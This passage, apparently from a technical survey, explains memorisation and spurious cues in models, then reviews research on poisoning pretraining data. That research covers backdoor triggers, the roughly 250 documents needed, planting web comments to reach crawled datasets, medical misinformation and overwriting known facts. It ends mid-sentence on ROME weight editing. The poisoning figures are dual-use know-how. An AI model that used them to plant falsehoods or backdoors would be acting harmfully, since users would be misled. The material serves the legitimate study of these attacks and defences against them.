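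The proof covers only linear models, and it must assume that the core feature has very little noise, since otherwise even a model that relied on it would make some mistakes. Bayat and colleagues also found signs of the same pattern in a neural network trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. They estimated how much the network's confidence in each example depended on having trained on it. This dependence was greater for birds on the unusual background, such as waterbirds on land, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them.

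### Why a larger model can rely on the cue more

The argument builds on earlier experiments with model size. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared small models with *overparameterised* ones, which have more than enough weights to fit every training example. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female. They divided each dataset into groups, such as blond men, and recorded each model's error rate on the group where it was highest.

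Networks of different sizes were compared on CelebA and Waterbirds using a training loss that gave every group equal weight. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. The largest networks fitted all the training images and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of their worst group. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a model too small to fit all the data and 42.4% among models that did fit it. With ordinary training, models of every size did badly on their worst group.

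A large model can reach zero training error in many ways. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the one that requires memorising the fewest examples. In the cow and camel example, a model that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions. If the animal's shape is hard to make out in 100 of the photographs, a model that relies on shape has to memorise those 100, so on this argument training favours the background.

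Their simulations support this explanation. Larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the cue fitted a large enough majority and was at least as easy to read as the core feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst-performing group. Replacing the cue with noise also removed their disadvantage.

### Training against the cue

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to discard most of the majority examples, leaving fewer in which the cue gives the right answer. An overparameterised model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and on the worst group. Giving the rare groups more weight did not have this effect, because a large model can memorise a heavily weighted example as easily as any other.

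Bayat and colleagues instead keep all the data and change the loss. Their method, *memorisation-aware training* (MAT), begins with two networks, each trained on a random half of the data. Each network then predicts the labels of the half it has not seen. It cannot have memorised those examples, so its mistakes tend to fall where the cue is misleading. The main model then trains on

loss = −log softmax(f(x) + log p(x))_y

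where f(x) is the model's raw score for each label and p(x) is the probability of each label according to the other networks, adjusted for their usual errors. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the right label. Suppose the networks give a camel on grass a 95% chance of being a cow. The logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05 are about −0.05 and −3, so the main model must score "camel" about 2.9 higher than "cow" just to reach even odds. For a cow on grass, the added terms already favour the right answer, so the model gains little by learning the background.

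These are the accuracies, in percent, when the researchers used labelled groups to choose the final model:

| Dataset | Average, standard training | Average, MAT | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 90.4 | 72.6 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 95.6 | 92.4 | 47.2 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 | 79.4 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 83.1 | 84.3 | 69.5 | 74.0 |

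The gains are much smaller on the two text datasets, MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic). Without group labels, MAT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments only from 67.2% to 68.1%. An older method built on the same pair of networks reached 72.2%.

Current language models are far more accurate on this kind of task, but they can still use its cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports a test on new sentence pairs in the style of MultiNLI, which no model could have memorised. Models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B labelled at least 98% of the intact pairs correctly. When the nouns were missing, accuracy fell 11–28 points less on pairs whose label a simple classifier could guess from the second sentence alone than on other pairs. This suggests that the models rely on cues when the text is incomplete,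 but not that they do so when it is intact.

### Details unrelated to the answer

Models can also store details that are unrelated to the answer. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) put a background of random noise around each training image. After training, they showed the model only the background and checked whether it gave the original image's label. Because the noise is independent of the label, any accuracy above chance must come from memorising which noise appeared with which image.

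For two simplified kinds of network, they prove a limit on the covariance between the model's output for the background and the label of the original image:

covariance ≤ A√(R · V)

R is the model's average squared error on new examples, and V is the variance of the labels. The term A measures how similar the background alone is to the full image in the model's internal features, and it depends partly on the network's design. If R falls to a quarter, the limit halves, so a model that generalises better stores fewer irrelevant details, other things being equal. The paper's experiments with standard image networks followed the same trend.

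Bombari and Mondelli give the example of a language model that completes "The address of … is" with the named person's address. Nothing in the name predicts the address, so the model has memorised the pairing. Their framework counts this as storing a spurious feature, but the pairing is also an ordinary fact.

### Rare facts have no rule to learn

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning sometimes requires memorisation. He defines how far a model has memorised the label of example i as

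mem(i) = P(right label for i, trained with i) − P(right label for i, trained without i)

If a model correctly names the founding year of a small museum in 95% of training runs that include the fact and 1% of those that don't, the score is the difference, 0.94. A score near zero means the model could infer the answer from the other examples.

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species. A few are common, but many are so rare that a training set contains only one example of each. Memorising that example helps with later ones if the subpopulation will probably turn up again, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is rarer still. A learner cannot tell from a single example which kind it has seen, so it has to memorise them all to do well on the useful ones.

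He also calculates how much a learner's error rises if it doesn't fit examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set. Suppose there are 50,000 possible items, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is about 15%.

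For factual knowledge, a subpopulation corresponds to all the questions that depend on one fact. Memorising the fact from a single page can help with all of them, if the model can recall it in different wordings. Memorisation is then the goal of training, and it is harmful when a model memorises as an exception something that a rule would have explained. Bayat and colleagues accept this distinction, describing memorisation as harmless when a model has already learned the true pattern and memorises only the remaining noise.

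Feldman shows that a learner may need to memorise even a wrong label if nothing else in the data contradicts it. Memorising the label is unnecessary, and can be harmful, if many similar examples contradict it. A rare falsehood can therefore enter the weights in the same way as a rare truth, whether someone planted it or made a mistake.

Some of Feldman's evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example. On a dataset of house-number photographs, a model trained with one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% without it. However, the noise these methods add could also explain some of the loss. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text support the theory, but memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels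 are wrong.

Language models fit this account at least roughly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that answering factual questions depends more on memorisation than the other tasks it compares do, and that this dependence is greater in larger models. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to new combinations of rare examples that a model has memorised separately.

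### How much a model can memorise

To measure a model's capacity, researchers have to separate what it has memorised from what it could work out. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have seen the answer or may have calculated it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data.

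They measure information by compression. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits. If a sentence takes 50 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the model under test, the 30 bits saved count as memorisation. If it takes 20 bits with both, the tested model has memorised nothing about the sentence, even if it predicts the sentence well.

Morris and colleagues first trained small GPT-style models on random sequences, so that the models could not generalise. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total information a model stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 35,700 sequences.

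Across models, the storage limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

When trained on ordinary text, the models also memorised until they were full. They then memorised less about each passage and began to predict new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

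This affects how the overparameterisation results apply to language models. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times that capacity. Compressing the text would narrow the gap, but the model still couldn't memorise all of it. Sagawa and colleagues' large classifiers could fit all their data, so they are more like a language model being fine-tuned on a small dataset than one being pretrained.

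Models with spare capacity don't always memorise first, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Some had ample room to memorise the training set but learned the general rule straight away, because that was faster. Only larger models memorised first. Random data took longer to memorise when it filled more of a model's capacity. By their fitted formula, data that fills 10% of capacity takes about 37 passes through the training set, and data that fills 40% takes about 1,000. If the same holds for exceptions to a cue, a larger model would memorise them sooner and have less time to learn the rule.

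Song and Ye also measured a capacity of only 0.785 bits per weight, so 3.6 isn't a constant for all models and training methods. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per weight in 2024, using invented facts instead of random tokens. They counted knowledge of facts, whereas Morris and colleagues, who got the 3.6 figure, counted every bit of improvement in a model's prediction of a sequence.

Li notes that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to store, since there are roughly 500 possibilities. A model with a billion weights could hold about 220 million founding years at 2 bits per weight, or 400 million at 3.6 bits. Real models store far fewer, because the weights must also encode the names that the years belong to, along with grammar and general skills.

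Li's comparison of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, also suggests that capacity limits factual knowledge. The share of his questions that a model answers correctly rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of weights doubles. Newer models do no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, even though they are much better at reasoning tasks.

### Removing memorised text also removes facts

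If facts depend on memorisation, removing whatever a model uses to recite its training text should also damage its recall of facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

Merullo and colleagues' method depends on *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, curvature is very high in some directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so their curvature is low when averaged over a lot of text. Directions used for many texts have moderate average curvature. The method therefore splits the feed-forward layers' weight matrices into components, ranks them by average curvature and removes those with the lowest.

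Before removing anything, they checked that the ranking distinguished memorised passages from other text. In layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

After the removal, the model recited much less of its training data, including passages that the researchers had not targeted. It also became consistently worse at recalling facts. It could still answer factual questions when the relevant text was in the prompt, so it had not simply lost the ability to understand questions or produce answers. Logical reasoning also survived, and on some tasks it improved.

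The separation is imperfect, because arithmetic also became worse even though it follows general rules. Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and factual recall both depend on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the particular question. A general attempt to remove memorised text is therefore likely to remove true facts as well.

### Confident errors from common associations

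Cues can mislead a model, but they can also reduce how much it has to store. Suppose the people in a dataset come from 200 cities in equal numbers. Storing one person's birthplace takes about 7.6 bits. If the surname determines the city for 90% of people and the rest are random, the average drops to about 1.2 bits, because the model mostly needs to store the exceptions. However, the same cue can lead the model to infer a birthplace for people it has no information about.

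Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how such cues affect *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false statements. Following Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments, they invented 20,000 people and trained GPT-2-style models on varied descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birthplace; otherwise, the attribute was random.

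They then tested whether standard detectors could tell recalled facts from invented ones. They took 2,000 people from the training data, invented others by changing middle names, and asked the model where the people in both groups were born. Some detectors used perplexity or the spread of the model's probabilities over possible tokens, on the assumption that a model is less certain when it is guessing. Another was a linear probe on the model's activations.

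Several detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but all became much worse as ρ rose to 0.9. The models increasingly gave non-existent people the birthplace associated with their surname, and did so confidently. Further training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented facts gave the same result. The form of the question could also be a cue. When a particular question template usually went with one profession, detection by perplexity fell from almost perfect to very poor.

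However, high confidence can be justified here. If 90% of people with a surname come from one city, guessing that city for a new person with the surname will usually be right. The detectors fail because they measure the model's confidence in an answer, when their task is to determine whether it has learned that particular fact.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for kernel regression, a simpler method that approximates very wide neural networks. In their setup, some regions of the data have a strong pattern and others are random. A model that fits all its training data and still generalises well becomes confident about unseen cases wherever the pattern is strong, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate those cases from the ones it was trained on. Unseen cases would be easy to detect if the model only memorised, but the model would then be useless on them.

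Training a model to say "I don't know" didn't solve the problem either. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion weights refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. In one model that was analysed more closely, nearly all the lost answers about known people were unnecessary refusals rather than false statements.

Nobody can set ρ directly for existing models, so Wang and colleagues measured how often the things named in a question and an answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles, dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. They then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When the overlap was higher, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more often. In the group with the most overlap,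 most detectors did little better than chance on the two smaller models. These findings are correlations, and overlap also tends to be high when an answer is correct, so overlap is a much less precise measure than ρ.

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on the society most closely linked to her profession, although it had probably seen the correct fact in training.

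In their figures, Adve's own name also overlaps more with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so the model may have drawn on text about her rather than on her profession alone. They didn't test whether the model had stored the correct answer, as Calderon and colleagues did for their facts. If it had, the association with the ACM kept the model from giving an answer that was still in its weights.

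## How false documents in training data become stored falsehoods

A language model learns false statements in the same way as true ones. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is accurate. Data poisoning can therefore teach a model a false claim. This is called *false-fact poisoning* if the model repeats the claim in answers to ordinary questions. Much of the research is about a different attack, the *backdoor*, which changes a model's behaviour only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called the *trigger*.

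### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how facts enter the weights. They used OLMo, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They resumed pretraining from versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either as exact copies or reworded each time.

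After each step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to a key phrase in a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership". Some test sentences copied the passage, some reworded it, and some combined information from several parts of it. In all three cases, the log probability jumped soon after each appearance of the passage and then declined until the next. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for sentences that combined information. A model therefore acquires a fact through many small gains that each partly fade.

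To track the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the key phrase. Suppose it was −10 before the passage first appeared, peaked at −6 after the last appearance and later fell to −9. The remaining share would be 1/4. In the experiments, this share fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the time that had passed:

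R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a log(t₂/t₁)

The model therefore lost about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 200 and 400. Forgetting slows over time, and a larger constant a means faster forgetting.

### Repetition and spacing

Exact copies produced larger gains than rewordings at first, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the model was at a similar level with either. This is consistent with the experiments on invented biographies, where varied wording helped.

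However, the advantage of rewording depended on the stage of training. In the 7-billion-weight versions trained on 170 billion and 500 billion tokens, a was lower for rewordings on all three kinds of test sentence. In the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, a for rewordings was slightly lower on copied sentences (0.18 against 0.20), the same on reworded ones and higher on sentences that combined information (0.19 against 0.16).

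If a fact's appearances are too far apart, the gain from each one fades completely before the next, and nothing accumulates however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues use the term *learnability threshold* for the longest gap that still lets gains accumulate. They suggest that this threshold explains why models fail to learn facts that few pages mention. They estimated it by extending the fitted line until R reached zero, and they acknowledge that the real threshold probably varies between facts.

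The threshold also depends on how much text the model processes in each training step. Cutting this from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, dozens of times shorter. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but neither gained more per exposure as pretraining continued. On this account, a larger dataset teaches a model more facts because it mentions more of them often enough.

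If a false claim appears on only one page, its effect on the model would therefore usually fade, but if many pages repeat it, the effects could accumulate. But Chang and colleagues' passages were about invented subjects, so nothing else in the training data contradicted them.

### From a web page to a training set

Before a false claim can affect a model, it has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely this is for a comment on a web page. They multiplied three probabilities:

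P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first factor, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training datasets. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones, then processed the copies with the software behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The program that removes menus and other clutter kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of those passed a quality filter. Multiplied together, these three rates mean that 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all three steps.

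The result is about 0.13%, or one comment in 750, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues note that this could be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways a saved page doesn't show. Other developers' filters may also let through more or less than Dolma 3's. The researchers tested posting only on local copies of common website software, not on real websites.

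They compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison assumes that someone comments on every page that allows it. It also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of the finished dataset, from which filters have removed most pages.

Advertisements can also place text on other people's websites, but that text does not appear in the version of the page that Common Crawl stores. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed nonsense text and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted opinions, so a plausible claim may survive rewriting that would remove a cruder attack.

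### What planted opinions did to trained models

Graf and colleagues measured the effect by training their own models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They added short exchanges to the training data that favoured one brand over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. This planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then checked how often the models gave a higher probability to the version of a new statement that favoured the promoted brand.

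The researchers repeated the test after *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to follow instructions using example requests and answers. The data for this stage contained no planted text. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model favoured the planted brand than a clean model of the same size did.

| Weights | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
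|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the highest poison rate shifted preferences by about 20 points in models of every size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%. The remaining effect in the larger models is uncertain because it was measured with 20 test statements for each pair of brands and no longer increases consistently with the amount of poison.

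The format of the planted text also affected how much of the shift remained. At the highest rate, the 1.3-billion-weight model kept a shift of 2.6 points from text laid out as a conversation with an assistant, and 2.2 points from text with question and answer labels. With plain comments, which had no labels, the shift fell from 18.2 points to −0.3. Instruction-tuned models answer in a conversational format, which may be why plain comments had a less lasting effect.

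An older experiment found more persistence. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the planted behaviour could survive later fine-tuning and safety training. Some of their poison also promoted one brand over another, and Graf and colleagues took their three brand pairs from it. Zhang and colleagues used text in a chat format, which is easier to filter out than an ordinary comment.

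Both groups tested preferences rather than facts. Graf and colleagues' clean models favoured the planted brands 52–55% of the time before tuning, so the poison had almost no existing preference to overturn. Poisoning a model that reliably answers "Paris" would mean overturning an established answer.

These experiments also can't show whether false web pages have already changed the weights of a chatbot that people use. False pages can change a chatbot's answers through web search alone, as Germain's hot dog page did. To show an effect on the weights, researchers would have to turn search off and rule out that the model would have made the same mistake without the false pages.

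### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of poisoned documents did not become less effective as models grew and trained on more text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

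The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, although a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a trigger that made an existing model, Pythia 6.9B, switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

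This is hard to reconcile with a fixed learnability threshold. If 250 documents are spread evenly, one appears about every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's data and about every billion tokens in the largest model's. The longer gaps should give the larger model more time to forget. Larger models gain more from each exposure, which may compensate. The trigger's rarity may also help, because later text should do little to change what the model does after it. Even so, when the researchers continued training Pythia on clean text, the language switch gradually became less reliable.

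Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of poison also matters more than its share of the training data for brand preferences. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the same poison rate meant far more planted text for a larger model. The 65-million-weight model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively. With ten times as much planted text, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points, although the larger model's poison rate was again a tenth of the smaller model's.

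Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to judge how practical an attack through comments would be. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a training set. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would have much less effect than 250 documents of that length.

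### Why false facts are different from triggers

A developer's own data is unlikely to contain a trigger phrase that an attacker invented, so the model learns almost everything about that phrase from the poisoned documents. If the poisoned documents instead make a false claim about the capital of France, the model also learns from all the pages that name Paris.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the training data completes "The capital of France is" with "Lyon" n_false times and with "Paris" n_true times. If the model gives "Lyon" a probability of q and "Paris" the rest, its total loss on these sentences is

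loss = −n_false log q − n_true log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when

q = n_false / (n_false + n_true)

With 250 false statements, q is about 1% if there are 25,000 true ones and about 96% if there are 10. With a trigger, n_true is zero and q is 100%, however much unrelated text the dataset contains.

By this calculation, the number of false statements needed depends on how many true statements about the same fact the training data contains. A larger dataset will usually contain more mentions of the capital of France, so 250 documents would not be enough for every model. The number might stay small for an obscure fact that appears on only a few pages, as Feldman's theory also implies.

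The calculation leaves out a lot. A real model can learn that one answer appears in encyclopedias and another in forum posts, and may give whichever one matches the style of the question. It also combines information from different wordings of the same fact. Because the model starts to forget a statement soon after training on it, statements that appear late in training may count for more than earlier ones.

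### How overall damage grows with the amount of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, also distinguish between scarce and plentiful clean data, but they study a model's general quality and not its knowledge of particular facts. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on data in which a trigger preceded random text or a French translation. They then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained without poison:

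Δ = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1

If poisoning raises perplexity from 20 to 21, the damage Δ is 0.05. Across a range of poison rates ε, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. The exponent a measures how quickly the damage falls as poison becomes rarer. It was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

This was unexpected because standard assumptions give an exponent of 2. The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so if a small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε². Halving the poison would then reduce the damage to a quarter.

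Halder and colleagues show how other exponents can arise in a simpler system, a linear regression in which a few examples have extremely large values. The regression limits the influence of these values, and the researchers choose the limit that minimises the damage at each poison rate. A number q describes the data, with a lower q meaning that extreme values are more common. The exponents are

a = q/(q + 2) when clean data is scarce

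a = 2 − 2/q when clean data is plentiful

If q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of only 10 when clean data is scarce, but by a factor of 100 when it is plentiful.

The regression learns many separate quantities, each from the examples relevant to it. When data is scarce, each quantity has only a few clean examples, so one poisoned example can change it drastically. Lowering the poison rate then affects fewer quantities, but those are still badly wrong. When data is plentiful, every quantity has enough clean examples to dilute the poison.

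The same reasoning could apply to facts that appear once in a dataset and facts that appear thousands of times, but Halder and colleagues neither modelled nor tested this. Their account of why language models follow the power law also depends on assumptions about training they have not confirmed, and their experiments used higher poison rates than most research on attacks. The theory is therefore weak evidence about how many documents it takes to implant a false fact.

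### Medical misinformation

Medical research provides more direct evidence. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical information into The Pile, a public dataset used to train language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with it made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

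That is the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, and it's more than six times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned the largest model tested by Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the three groups measured different outcomes. But the medical result shows that an attack can work at a very low rate without a trigger.

The number of true statements about each topic may help explain this. According to the paper's supplementary information, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Misinformation that makes up a tiny share of the whole dataset could easily be a large share of the text about a rarely mentioned drug.

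It would also explain why the benchmarks did not detect the problem. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a false claim about one treatment affects the score only if a question depends on that claim. Good results on general medical questions are therefore weak evidence that no one has poisoned a particular topic.

### Replacing facts that a model already knows

Developers sometimes update a finished model by training it further on plain text, which is called *continued pretraining*. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used this in *Layer of Truth* to test whether false statements can replace facts that a model already holds. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 items. The false versions included claims that Marseille is the capital of France and that gold has atomic number 78. The statements appeared in several styles, such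 as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia articles.

The researchers varied the share of false statements and then asked the models about the facts. They sorted the answers into correct, false and ambiguous, where ambiguous answers matched neither version. They also decoded the vectors after each layer to see whether the correct or the false answer scored higher. In the table, a positive score favours the correct answer.

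| Share of statements that were false | False answers | Average score in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | above 0 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

The 7-billion-weight model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. The paper's abstract says poisoning of 50–100% flipped more than 55% of answers, but the detailed results support this only at 90% and 100%.

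At 50%, the average score favoured the false answer, although only about 30% of the models' answers were false. The two measures can differ because the score compares just two answers, and because an average can hide large differences between facts.

The results are close to what the calculation about competing statements predicts. Typically 25–35% of answers were ambiguous. If we assume 30% and exclude those answers, false answers make up roughly 10% of the rest when 10% of the statements are false, just over 40% when half are, and about 80–90% at the two highest levels. The models seem to have followed the balance of true and false in the new statements, with only limited protection from the much larger number of true statements in their original training.

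Churina and colleagues report that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is consistent with the idea that true statements protect popular facts, because those statements can only counteract false ones if they are still in the training data. Here the new data consisted entirely of statements about the selected items, whereas a real update would also contain a great deal of other text, some of it repeating the correct answers. The experiment's 10% poison ratio is therefore a share of the statements about a fact, and is not comparable with a rate of 0.1% in pretraining.

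Models often kept their original preference for many steps and then switched to the false answer within a few. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. These abrupt switches are compatible with the gradual gains that Chang and colleagues saw, because the probability of a false answer can rise slowly, and the model's preference changes only when that probability exceeds the correct answer's.

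The training also damaged more than the selected facts. When the researchers asked models to justify false answers, models early in the poisoning gave coherent explanations, but after more than 1,000 steps the explanations broke down into repetition or fragments. Scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, much more than after similar training on true statements. This makes the result less like a realistic attack, in which a false claim would appear among varied text and leave the model's other abilities intact.

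### Whether the original fact survives

Churina and colleagues describe the process as overwriting knowledge, but their measurements allow another explanation. When at least half of the statements were false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in layers 25–36 of a 36-layer model. For some questions, such as which animal runs fastest, the vectors favoured the correct answer until layer 26, then the false one. For others, they switched as early as layer 9.

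To find out which layers mattered, the researchers ran the original and the poisoned model on the same question. They copied the vector at the last position of the prompt from one layer of the original model into the same layer of the poisoned one. Copying from a late layer restored the preference for the correct answer most often, in up to 56.8% of cases. It helped less when the poisoned model strongly preferred the false answer.

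This method tends to make late layers look important because the vector at the last position of a late layer already contains most of the model's answer, so copying the vector largely copies the answer. The decoding is also least reliable in the early layers.

If most of the change happens in the late layers, though, some poisoned models may still retrieve the correct answer and then suppress it. The training would have changed which of two stored answers the model gives, without erasing the correct one.

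## Changing a fact by editing the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change a fact without planting documents, by calculating new values for a few weight matrices. Many methods for doing this build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT models recall facts, then worked out how to change the weights there.

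### Causal tracing

They located recall with causal tracing, which Choe and colleagues later used to compare model families. The method runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save the vector at every position and layer. For the next run they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable. The last run has the same noise, but they put back one of the saved vectors. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that vector:

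effect = P(answer with noise, one vector restored) − P(answer with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only what the feed-forward layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when processing its last token.

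### The rank-one edit

ROME changes one of these layers. Geva and colleagues called each pattern that such a layer responds to a key. Meng and colleagues instead use "key" for the whole list of match strengths, so matches of 2, 0 and 0.5 give the key k = (2, 0, 0.5). The layer's second weight matrix, W, converts this key into the output Wk. The edited matrix is

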